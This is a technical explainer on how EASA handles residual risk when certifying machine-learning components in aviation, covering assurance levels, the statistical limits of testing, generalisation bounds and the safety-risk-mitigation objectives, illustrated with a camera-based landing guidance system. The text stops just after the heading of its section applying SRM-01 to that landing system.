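# Safety risk mitigation for residual uncertainty in certifying machine-learning components in aviation

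## How aircraft systems are certified and where machine learning does not fit

Safety risk mitigation (SRM) is part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) guidance on artificial intelligence in aviation. Under SRM, an applicant adds protection around a machine-learning component, such as a monitor that checks the component's outputs or a conventional function that can take over. In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024), EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and the added protection is meant to cover the risk that remains.

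Aviation regulators normally approve aircraft software because its developers can account for every part of it. The developers of a machine-learning component often cannot do this, because the component learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Approving such a component would therefore be unusual for a regulator.

### Severity, probability and assurance levels

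A company that seeks approval for an aircraft or a piece of equipment (the applicant) begins with a functional hazard assessment. The applicant lists the functions of the aircraft and its systems, then identifies what would happen if each function stopped or, often worse, continued with wrong outputs. Each harmful outcome is called a failure condition, and its severity determines much of the later certification work.

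For large aeroplanes, regulators set a ceiling on how often a failure condition of each severity may occur. The industry standard ARP4754A ties the same severities to development assurance levels (DALs), which run from A, the strictest, down to E for functions with no effect on safety. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reproduce the standard's scale, which in simplified form looks like this:

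| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or a little more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
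| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |

A given catastrophic failure condition must therefore occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Large aeroplanes must also be designed so that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause one.

The probability and the DAL deal with different kinds of failure. Hardware wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of design mistakes, which are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever a triggering input arrives, so nobody has a credible failure rate to enter into the calculation. Aviation controls these mistakes through rigorous development instead. A higher DAL requires more checks, more independence between developers and verifiers, and more evidence for the authority. Level A software is therefore approved on evidence of careful development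 rather than a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

Durand and colleagues illustrate the grading with a hypothetical hazard analysis for an aircraft on approach. A wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and requires level A. A wrong latitude is hazardous and requires level B. Machine learning is used only to detect the runway, and failure to do so is major and requires level C, with a permitted probability of 10⁻⁴. Their figures are per approach, not per flight hour, so they do not match the table exactly.

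### From requirement to code

This rigour is called development assurance. Engineers usually draw the process as a V, with requirements and code on the left side and tests on the right. They break the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for systems, then for individual pieces of hardware and software, and finally into code. They then test each level against its requirements, from the smallest pieces up to the whole aircraft.

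According to Durand and colleagues, the software standard DO-178C requires developers to be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check that code and the results of those tests. For example, if a warning must sound below a certain height, a few lines of code compare the measured height with that threshold, and tests just above and just below it check that the code works. Developers must also be able to trace code back to a requirement. Code without one is suspect because it might do something that nobody asked for.

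A trained neural network breaks this trace in several places. A network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, a training program tunes until the outputs match the examples. It may have millions of parameters, and which ones matter changes with the input, so nobody can trace a single parameter to its effect on the output. The parameters also don't originate in a requirement. An engineer can derive the numbers in a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for combining noisy measurements, from physics, but a network's parameters come from the data, so tracing them would require tracing the data too. The inner layers of a deep network also form intermediate representations of the input that people cannot interpret, so inspecting them does not show which requirement they serve.

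The difficulty is that the code that runs the network does not specify the behaviour that matters for safety, even though that code is fairly ordinary software and engineers can print out every parameter.

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that requirements passed down from system to component may not fully describe learned behaviour. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) go further in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), calling the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. That is probably too sweeping, because in the Concept Paper EASA keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and changes the method only for the layers that rely on learning.

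One response is to treat the network as a black box. Durand and colleagues propose giving it a DAL and a permitted failure probability, roughly as engineers do for a hardware part, and then estimating how often it actually fails across the conditions it will meet. They argue that network architectures change too fast to certify one by one, and that allowing only interpretable models would give up safety improvements. They report that EASA regards such an estimate as necessary but not sufficient. Their design also uses conventional subsystems to bound and monitor the network's output.

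### Learning assurance and EASA's wider framework

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which it defines as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the result performs, generalises and is robust as required. A model generalises if it performs adequately on operational data not used in training, and it is robust if it does so in all foreseeable conditions, including adverse ones. This shifts much of the burden of proof from the code to the data and the training process.

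EASA developed the process with Daedalean, a company that develops machine vision for aircraft. It is shaped like a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers set requirements for the data, collect and label it, then train and verify the model, repeating these steps until the performance is good enough. In the second V, they turn the trained model into the software and hardware that will fly, and verify it again because the conversion can change how the model behaves.

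Learning assurance applies to what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, the bounded group of hardware and software that contains the trained model and the conventional steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The existing standards still apply to the conventional parts of the system.

Each constituent has an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions under which it should work. The ODD refines a broader operational domain that the applicant defines for the whole system. It determines which data the developers must collect, so a condition they leave out can be missing from both the training data and the test data. In service, the ODD is also a reference for checking incoming data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper by DLR researchers, notes that EASA offers only limited guidance on how to derive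 an ODD from system-level assumptions and keep the two traceable to each other.

There are two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a detailed view of how the model produces its results. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need information when it is useful for their task and in the right amount of detail.

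EASA groups its AI guidance into four building blocks. The first, trustworthiness analysis, always applies in full and requires the applicant to describe the application and assess its safety, security and ethics. AI assurance covers learning assurance, development explainability and data recording. Human factors for AI covers operational explainability and how people and AI-based systems work together. Safety risk mitigation addresses the residual risk when an applicant cannot meet all the objectives of the AI assurance and human factors blocks.

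How deep the work goes depends partly on criticality and partly on the AI level, which describes how much authority people hand over.

- At Level 1 the system assists. It improves the information a person has (1A) or supports the choice of a decision or action (1B), and the person still takes every decision and carries out every action.
- At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. The division of tasks may follow a pattern set in advance (2A, cooperation) or change as the work proceeds (2B, collaboration).
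- At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority. A person safeguards it remotely (3A) or nobody supervises it (3B).

EASA has since added a Level 0 for systems that process information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

The Concept Paper is not binding law, but according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying earlier versions to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a particular project. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Issue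 2 of the Concept Paper covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only models that stay frozen after approval. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge).

### The visual landing guidance system

An annex to Issue 2 applies the guidance to Daedalean's landing aid, a convenient running example. EASA does not present the example as a finished certification case. For instance, the studies behind it did not set out the complete system requirements that a real assessment would need.

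The system guides pilots of general aviation aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day, in weather clear enough to fly by sight. Its only external sensor is a forward-facing, high-resolution camera on the nose. The system recognises and tracks the runways in view, and the pilot selects one or uses the one already in the flight plan. During the final descent, the cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is to the side of the intended glide path and how far above or below it. A radio-based instrument landing system provides similar information but needs transmitters on the ground.

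Only two steps in the chain use machine learning. Conventional software first prepares the camera image, and a convolutional neural network then finds the runway in it. Conventional software crops the image around the runway, and the network works out the runway's geometry from the crop. People created the training examples by marking the four corners of the runway in every image. Conventional software then uses the geometry to calculate the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway), filters the successive estimates and derives the deviations from the glide path. The filtering steadies the display and also improves safety by keeping the probability of error from building up exponentially from frame to frame. The system attaches an uncertainty and a validity flag to every output. Other conventional software checks the camera, the images and the system's internal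 health, decides whether to enable the output, and signals when the pilot should abandon the landing.

In this landing example, the operational domain includes altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) adds image properties such as brightness and contrast. Developers split the data by runway and by landing so that the test images include runways the network had not trained on. A separate group assembled the test set, which the developers could not access during development.

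EASA classes the system as Level 1A because it shows the pilot information and suggests no action. It can still contribute to failure conditions with a severity of up to hazardous, since the AI level reflects who decides and acts, not the consequences of a wrong output. For example, a pilot who trusts a false glide path close to the ground can be in serious danger even though the system does not control the aircraft. The studies also discuss connecting the system to an autopilot, though the flight tests did not include this. If it were connected, EASA would consider more severe failure conditions and probably a classification of Level 2 or higher.

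On the large-aeroplane scale, a hazardous failure condition leads to level B, and the example is close to EASA's limit for machine learning. EASA will initially accept no AI/ML constituent that contains a level A or B item (an individual piece of hardware or software). It also does not allow assurance levels to be reduced within the constituent. Its reasons are that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that nobody has yet settled how to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, the highest level allowed is D.

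The landing system does not necessarily breach the limit, because it is meant for general aviation, where the lightest aeroplanes have less demanding probability targets and, in some cases, lower DALs for the same severity. On a large aeroplane, the network could not perform a level B function by itself. The applicant would have to provide part of the protection outside the constituent and show how effective that protection is.

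## Residual risk and what testing can show about it

How much protection an applicant needs around an AI/ML constituent depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after learning assurance. Risk remains when the applicant has only partly met EASA's learning-assurance and explainability objectives, or when the evidence is not enough to determine how the model behaves.

This is narrower than "whatever could still go wrong", which conflates a known error rate, uncertainty about that rate, inputs outside the ODD, and objectives the applicant has not met.

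A known error rate is a performance figure rather than a residual risk. Suppose tests establish that the landing system's network misplaces a runway corner in 1 image out of 100. The network is frozen, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, and chance comes from which images turn up. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) therefore defines a model's failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. Engineers can enter that number in the safety assessment and design the system to tolerate it.

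The error rate is uncertain because the number of tests is limited. Ten errors in 1,000 independent images give an estimated rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. More images of the right kind narrow the range. Any uncertainty the applicant cannot remove is part of the residual risk.

The measured rate does not apply to inputs outside the ODD, such as images of a landing at night, because it describes a different population of images. EASA asks applicants to include some out-of-distribution cases when they test robustness, but developers can only test conditions they have thought of. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) uses the term "unknown unknowns" for the rest, meaning events whose nature, likelihood and consequences are all unknown. These events add to residual risk whenever the inputs they produce can reach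 the model.

An unmet objective is a gap in the argument for approval. For example, the applicant may be unable to show that the training images contain the right mix of runways, or to explain why the network fails on some of them. The model may still be good, but the authority lacks a reason to believe it is, and no formula can convert a missing explanation into a rate of failures per flight hour.

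In statistics, a model's risk is its average error on new data, while in aviation risk combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity, so a model can have a low statistical risk and still be dangerous. Delseny and colleagues point out that the loss function, which scores a model's errors during training, usually doesn't account for their effect on safety. It may penalise a car's vision system equally for missing a pedestrian and for detecting one who isn't there, though the first error can kill someone and the second leads to needless braking.

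### How far failure-free testing goes

The best possible result of a test campaign is no failures. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p, which for small p is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, a thousand trials without a failure can therefore show at most that the failure probability is below about 0.003.

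The same calculation works for hours of operation if failures arrive at a constant average rate:

| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Two papers from 1993 made this argument for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Even testing 10,000 copies at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a sound statistical decision. To limit the chance of rejecting a good system to 5% and the chance of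 accepting one ten times worse to 1%, they would need three failures, which would take 342 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models as a possible shortcut. These models use the record of bugs found and fixed so far to predict how reliable a program will become. They fitted one to data from an earlier experiment and found that, for one program, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. They noted that, in theory, 16 days of testing are enough for a system that receives one input a month, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. A digital flight control system, however, handles ten or more inputs a second.

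Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer should believe after a test without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with a strong belief in the program's reliability, and that belief needs evidence too.

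A good development record provides some confidence. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the estimated chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore still leave a 1 in 12 chance that it fails on the next project. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long failure-free test raises confidence, but not dramatically. If a failure does occur, developers can't simply fix it and continue the same test count, because the fix may introduce a new fault.

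The targets are defensible. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means a roughly 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They also thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers apply them to everything else.

Testing can still support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but finds that in practice the bound is not low enough for avionics. A few thousand hours of testing can support a target of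 10⁻³, but testing cannot support a target of 10⁻⁷ before an aircraft enters service.

For conventional software, evidence of careful development makes up for what testing cannot show. An applicant with a learned component lacks part of that evidence and so depends more on testing, but testing cannot replace the missing evidence for the more severe failure conditions.

### Generalisation bounds

The 3/n rule uses only test results. Statistical learning theory offers another kind of guarantee, a generalisation bound, which starts from the model's performance on its training data. Under EASA's objective LM-04, the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, and under LM-14 the applicant must verify them with the test data.

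The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the training data and its expected error in operation. A generalisation bound is a statement that this gap is smaller than some tolerance ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over random draws of the training data. For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training sets of that size would produce a model whose operational error is within one percentage point of its training error.

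The classic bounds depend on how flexible the model family is. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the largest number of examples to which the family can fit every possible assignment of two labels. For N training examples, EASA gives the bound as

gap < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

For a hypothetical network family with a VC dimension of one million, trained on one million images, the formula gives a gap of up to about 0.83. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this guarantees almost nothing. Lowering this bound to 0.01 would take more than 100 billion images.

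The formula gives such pessimistic values because it has to hold for every model in the family and every distribution of data. A deep network is flexible enough to memorise its training set, and that flexibility raises the bound even if training has produced a model that behaves well. EASA acknowledges that the values for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggests that reducing the model's complexity by compressing it may help.

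Newer methods take more account of the particular network and how it was trained. One family, PAC-Bayes, treats the network as a random draw from a distribution of networks. The bound then depends on how far training has moved that distribution from a starting one, the prior. According to *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024), researchers obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks by choosing the prior based on how the standard training algorithm works. However, a non-vacuous bound only has to rule something out, so a guarantee that the error rate is below 40% would qualify.

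EASA's *MLEAP* research project, which reported in May 2024, tested selected bounds on three aviation problems: speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of aircraft damage in photographs, and collision avoidance for drones. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The project's consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, also warned that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network can score better yet perform worse on new data. It recommended supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of examples to attach a reliable level of confidence to each prediction.

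Meanwhile, EASA allows applicants to use bounds that they calculate from the test set and that do not depend on the model's complexity. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent test examples needed as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Halving the tolerance therefore requires a test set four times as large. If the developers change the model because of poor results, the test set may no longer be independent, and they may have to collect another.

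Even a tight bound applies only to the average error on data drawn from the same distribution as the sample. It does not limit the error in operation if the sample does not represent operating conditions, and it cannot be used to determine how many errors the aircraft can tolerate.

### From missed images to a missed alert

Authorities set safety targets per flight or flight hour, while developers measure a vision network's errors per image. EASA wants applicants to feed the final test performance back into the safety assessment, but Pai observes that the available guidance doesn't explain how to derive a model's requirements from a safety target. His paper works through the example of a system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs in camera images and warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches one.

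1. The safety assessment classes a malfunction of the alert as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the possible causes. After adjustments for the average flight length and number of signs, the share for failing to confirm a sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
2. The network examines 12 successive images in the time available. Conventional software confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them, so 7 or more misses mean no alert.
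3. If each image has the same miss probability p, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of no alert is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
4. This probability reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of no alert down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.
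5. The network must therefore find the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one. Pai takes half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124 as the tolerance, 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality then calls for at least 26,393 independent samples.

A system can therefore miss the sign on one approach in 20,000 even if its network misses it in one image out of ten. Butler and Finelli's calculation was much harsher partly because it counted any single wrong output as a system failure.

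The improvement depends on the misses being independent, and they are not. Successive frames show the same sign in the same light, through the same dirt on the lens. Suppose the sun's glare makes the network miss the sign in every frame on 1 approach in 100, and the network misses about 9% of frames at random on the other 99. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the network meets the per-image requirement. But the system fails on at least 1 approach in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

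Pai acknowledges that the frames are correlated. He argues that the binomial model is still suitable for setting requirements, as long as it isn't used to verify them, and that the applicant must verify them on realistic, correlated sequences. This division is reasonable, but it makes the per-image score much less useful as evidence. As the glare example shows, a network can pass at 10% while the system fails. The applicant also has to test whole approaches. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed alert, and thousands of frames cut from a few hundred taxi runs can't substitute for them.

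The landing system's filter has a similar weakness, since an error that persists throughout the approach passes straight through it.

The example is also an easy one. Pai assumes that the camera works perfectly and that nothing else in view resembles the sign. He leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic. The failure condition is also only minor. If the limit were 10⁻⁷ per approach, the same direct check would take 30 million approaches.

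### Applying the definition to two models

Consider two versions of the landing system's network, each tested on 100,000 images. One makes 1,000 errors and the other makes none.

For the network with 1,000 errors, suppose that the images are independent and representative of the whole ODD, and that the applicant has met every objective. The error rate is 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.94% to 1.06%. Residual risk is small here even though errors are frequent, because engineers know the error rate closely. The rate may be far too high for the system, but they can design for it as they would for any component with a known weakness. If the system can tolerate one undetected error in 100,000 images, for instance, a monitor has to catch 999 of every 1,000 errors.

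That verdict holds only if the applicant also knows where the errors occur. The MLEAP researchers asked how the errors of a model with 95% accuracy are distributed. If nearly all the landing network's errors occur at one airport with faded runway markings, a pilot landing there would face an error rate much higher than 1%. EASA therefore expects the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters, such as each time of day combined with each distance from the runway. With only an average, the applicant would know less about how the model behaves, and the residual risk would be larger.

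Suppose that all the test images for the network with no errors came from landings with the sun high, while 10% of the landings in the ODD take place with the sun low. The 3/n rule then puts the network's error rate below 0.003% only for the other 90%. With a low sun the network might make no errors or fail every time, so its error rate over the whole ODD could be as high as about 10%. Its residual risk is much larger than that of the network with 1,000 errors, and engineers have no basis for calculating how many errors a monitor must catch.

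This applicant has also failed to meet EASA's objective that data be representative. Checking the spread of simple quantities such as time of day or image brightness would reveal the missing low-sun landings. Other gaps are harder to find. EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and the MLEAP team found that every method it tried for assessing representativeness gave imprecise results that needed expert interpretation. Another million images with the sun high would lower the 3/n figure tenfold, but the possible error rate over the whole ODD would still be about 10%.

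## What EASA's safety risk mitigation block asks for

EASA wrote the safety risk mitigation (SRM) block for gaps that are harder to close than missing test images of low-sun landings, which an applicant can collect. The block takes up about two pages in section C.5 of the Concept Paper's Issue 2 and contains two objectives. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the AI/ML constituent needs extra protection, and under SRM-02 provides any that is needed.

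### Why EASA expects gaps

EASA accepts that fully covering the explainability and learning-assurance objectives could be impractical for some applications. For example, the developers of the landing system might show that its network misplaces a runway corner in 1 in 100 images but be unable to explain what those images have in common. They would then have good evidence of performance but only partial coverage of the explainability objectives. Mitigation may address the residual risk.

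EASA also asks for risk mitigation because AI is new to aviation. Until operators have gained experience with it in service, EASA wants precautions that reduce the risk to people on board, third parties and critical infrastructure. On this reasoning, even an applicant who has met every objective might need a backup for the first few years.

The two reasons are not entirely consistent. A note in the same section limits SRM to cases where the applicable explainability and learning-assurance objectives are only partially covered, so an applicant with full coverage but no service history would not need SRM. But in-service experience is also among the considerations for SRM-01, so EASA could still raise the lack of it. Such an applicant would be wise to settle the matter with the agency early.

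EASA's stated intent is to minimise, as far as practicable, the probability that the constituent produces unintended or unexplainable outputs. This does not quite match the means it lists, which in practice serve to keep an unsafe output from taking effect. For example, a monitor that blanks a false glide path keeps the pilot from seeing it, but the network still calculates it. The constituent includes conventional post-processing, so a monitor placed there would reduce the bad outputs that leave the constituent, but it would also be less independent of the function it checks.

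### Deciding whether protection is necessary

Under SRM-01, the applicant should determine whether it has sufficiently covered the explainability and learning-assurance objectives. If not, it needs an additional dedicated layer of protection that reduces the residual risk to an acceptable level.

The applicant makes this decision once the activities under all the other building blocks "are defined", before they are complete. Deciding early is practical because engineers find it hard to add a second sensor or an independent computer to a finished design. However, the decision then rests on a forecast of coverage. If later tests show, for example, that the network fails whenever the sun is low, the applicant has to reopen the decision.

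EASA lists five considerations:

- how far the applicant has covered the explainability objectives;
- how far the applicant has covered the learning-assurance objectives;
- any relevant in-service experience;
- the AI level, since mitigation is more likely to be necessary at higher levels;
- the criticality of the constituent, since mitigation is more likely to be necessary the more the constituent is involved in critical functions.

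EASA gives no weights or thresholds, and counting the unmet objectives would be a poor substitute, because failing to show that the training images represent the ODD could matter more than a dozen gaps in configuration records. EASA does tell applicants to re-examine qualitative evidence, such as an expert's opinion that the images "look representative".

The strategy should also be proportionate to what EASA calls the "residual risk/unknown". This is difficult to apply literally, because an applicant cannot measure what is unknown. One defensible approach is to assume the worst wherever evidence is missing. The applicant with no low-sun images would design the protection as if the network were wrong on every low-sun landing, even though it might work perfectly.

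### Providing the protection

For SRM-02, EASA lists two means an applicant may use. The main one is to monitor the constituent's output, passivate the AI-based system when the output is wrong, and recover through a traditional backup system. EASA gives a safety net as an example. The other is to let the user switch off the function, when relevant, so that erroneous outputs are not a distraction. The section's introduction also mentions "licensing" an AI-based agent, but EASA does not include this in the list for SRM-02.

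The monitoring option has three parts: detecting a wrong output, removing it, and recovering from its loss. One part alone is not a safety net. Suppose the landing system's monitor detects a false glide path. If it only records the event, the pilot still follows the wrong guidance. If it blanks the display, the pilot no longer sees the wrong guidance but may be at a low height with nothing to replace it. Recovery requires another source of guidance or a procedure such as abandoning the landing.

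Applicants have to derive the monitor's detection rate, the backup's reliability target and the time limit for the switch, because EASA does not set these figures. They do so by including the mitigation functions in the safety assessment and, if necessary, defining safety requirements for those functions and verifying that the functions meet them. In this respect a monitor is like other aircraft equipment, which can fail to act or can act when nothing is wrong.

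Those requirements may include what EASA calls "an appropriate level of independence" from the AI/ML constituent. The safety assessment determines what level is appropriate. Without enough independence, a single event could disrupt both a landing aid's guidance and the monitor that checks it. Examples include dirt on the lens of a shared camera, failure of a shared power supply, and an error in a runway database that both use.

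### The limits of the block

Mitigation cannot make up for gaps in the trustworthiness analysis, which includes the safety, security and ethics assessments. The safety assessment, for example, shows how severe a wrong output is, and without it the applicant can't judge whether a proposed monitor is good enough or show that it works.

The security and ethics assessments deal with problems that a monitor often can't fix. An attacker who can alter the camera feed may be able to deceive the monitor too. EASA has separate objectives under which the applicant identifies such threats and verifies the security controls against them. The ethics assessment includes compliance with data protection law, and a backup instrument in the cockpit can't remedy the unlawful collection of personal data.

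It is less clear whether SRM covers the human factors objectives. In its overview of the four blocks, EASA describes SRM as a response to gaps in both AI assurance and human factors, but section C.5 covers only explainability and learning assurance. Operational explainability fits both descriptions, while an objective such as HF-28, under which the system should tolerate users' errors, fits only the broader one. The mismatch probably comes from a reorganisation between issues. In Issue 1 (2021), EASA treated learning assurance and explainability as two separate blocks. In Issue 2, it divided the explainability objectives between AI assurance and human factors but kept the old names in SRM-01. The narrower reading is safer for an applicant because the note that supports it includes the word "solely".

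Mitigation also does not lift EASA's initial limit on criticality, which excludes level A and B items even if the constituent has a good monitor.

An applicant also cannot develop an item inside the constituent to a lower assurance level than the function requires. For conventional systems, engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for an item if a hazardous event requires several independent items to fail together. EASA does not accept this argument for items inside the constituent, such as two networks that check each other. The rule does not settle how engineers may divide a function between the constituent and conventional equipment outside it, so an applicant with a level B function has to seek any reduction in level through that division.

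The limit differs between airborne and ground systems. EASA's levelling table, which shows where each objective applies, puts aircraft DALs and air traffic management's software assurance levels (SWALs) on a common scale from AL 1 to AL 5. The SRM objectives appear to apply from AL 1 to AL 4 and to be at the applicant's discretion at AL 5. The monitoring objectives EXP-04 to EXP-07 appear to apply only from AL 1 to AL 3.

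| Common scale | Aircraft | Air traffic management | EXP-04 to EXP-07 | SRM-01 and SRM-02 | Accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL 1 | DAL A | SWAL 1 | Apply | Apply | No |
| AL 2 | DAL B | None | Apply | Apply | No |
| AL 3 | DAL C | SWAL 2 | Apply | Apply | Aircraft only |
| AL 4 | None | SWAL 3 | Discretionary | Apply | Yes |
| AL 5 | DAL D | SWAL 4 | Discretionary | Discretionary | Yes |

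EASA's limit is ambiguous at the AL 3 row. In one sentence, EASA excludes levels A and B for aircraft items, SWAL 1 and 2, and AL 1 to 3. Read literally, the exclusion of AL 3 would also rule out DAL C, which makes little sense when EASA names only A and B for aircraft items. The most sensible reading is that aircraft equipment can go up to level C, while air traffic systems must stop one row lower. EASA gives no reason for the difference and says it will revisit the whole limit once it has more experience with machine learning.

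The word "applicable" in the note on partial coverage also limits which gaps SRM has to fill. At level D, for example, generalisation bounds appear to be discretionary. An applicant who omits them therefore has no gap in coverage for SRM to fill, even though the uncertainty about how the model generalises is the same as at level C.

### When a monitor counts as mitigation

Monitors also appear among the explainability objectives, which makes it harder to say what SRM adds. EASA wants the applicant to design the system with four abilities:

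| Objective | What the system should be able to do | Example in the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how much confidence the output deserves, based on measurements or a quantified uncertainty | Attach an uncertainty to the estimated position |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the boundaries for which performance is guaranteed, in both range and distribution | Flag an image that is too dark or unlike the training images |
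| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries | Flag a position that jumps 50 metres between frames |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level | Flag an estimate whose uncertainty is too large for use near the ground |

Related objectives outside SRM also overlap with it. Under the learning-assurance objective DA-02, the applicant should write requirements for monitoring the ODD, monitoring performance and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. Under HF-32, the system should be able to propose a solution to a failure, and EASA's examples include backup systems and manual processes.

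Suppose an applicant cannot show that the landing system's training images represent every kind of runway, and offers the confidence monitor as SRM. EASA already requires that monitor at level C, even from an applicant whose images are fully representative. Accepting it as SRM would therefore count it twice, so the monitor on its own does not make up for the missing evidence.

The wording of the objectives offers a way to separate the two uses. Under EXP-05 to EXP-07, the system must be able to monitor, and EASA wants the results recorded, but the system doesn't have to act on a warning. The means listed under SRM-02 extend to passivation and recovery, and the applicant has to evaluate the mitigation in the safety assessment. A monitor can therefore reasonably count as SRM when the applicant connects it to a response that makes the bad output harmless and shows that this addresses a particular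 gap in coverage.

Such a claim is still weak if the gap also affects the monitor. For example, developers might train a network to estimate both the runway's position and its own uncertainty, using images that include no low-sun landings. In low sun, the network may then place the runway in the wrong position and still output high confidence. Connecting this confidence monitor to a backup would help little, because the monitor might never trigger the switch. A check based on different information would address this gap better, so EASA's remark about independence matters in practice here.

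An applicant can also use one monitor to compensate for the lack of another. If the developers cannot produce a trustworthy confidence estimate, they have only partly met EXP-04 and EXP-07. Because these are explainability objectives, SRM may compensate for what is missing. A conventional function outside the constituent could compare the network's result with measurements from another sensor. The applicant could then explain well what the mitigation adds.

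The problem is smaller for air traffic systems. The highest level EASA will accept for them is SWAL 3, where the SRM objectives appear to apply and EXP-04 to EXP-07 appear to be discretionary. An output monitor can therefore add to the baseline requirements at this level. The applicant still has to account for DA-02, which appears to apply at every level, so the baseline already includes some monitoring requirements.

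### The landing system under SRM-01

Three of the five considerations suggest that the visual landing guidance system needs mitigation, even if its developers do everything EASA could reasonably ask.

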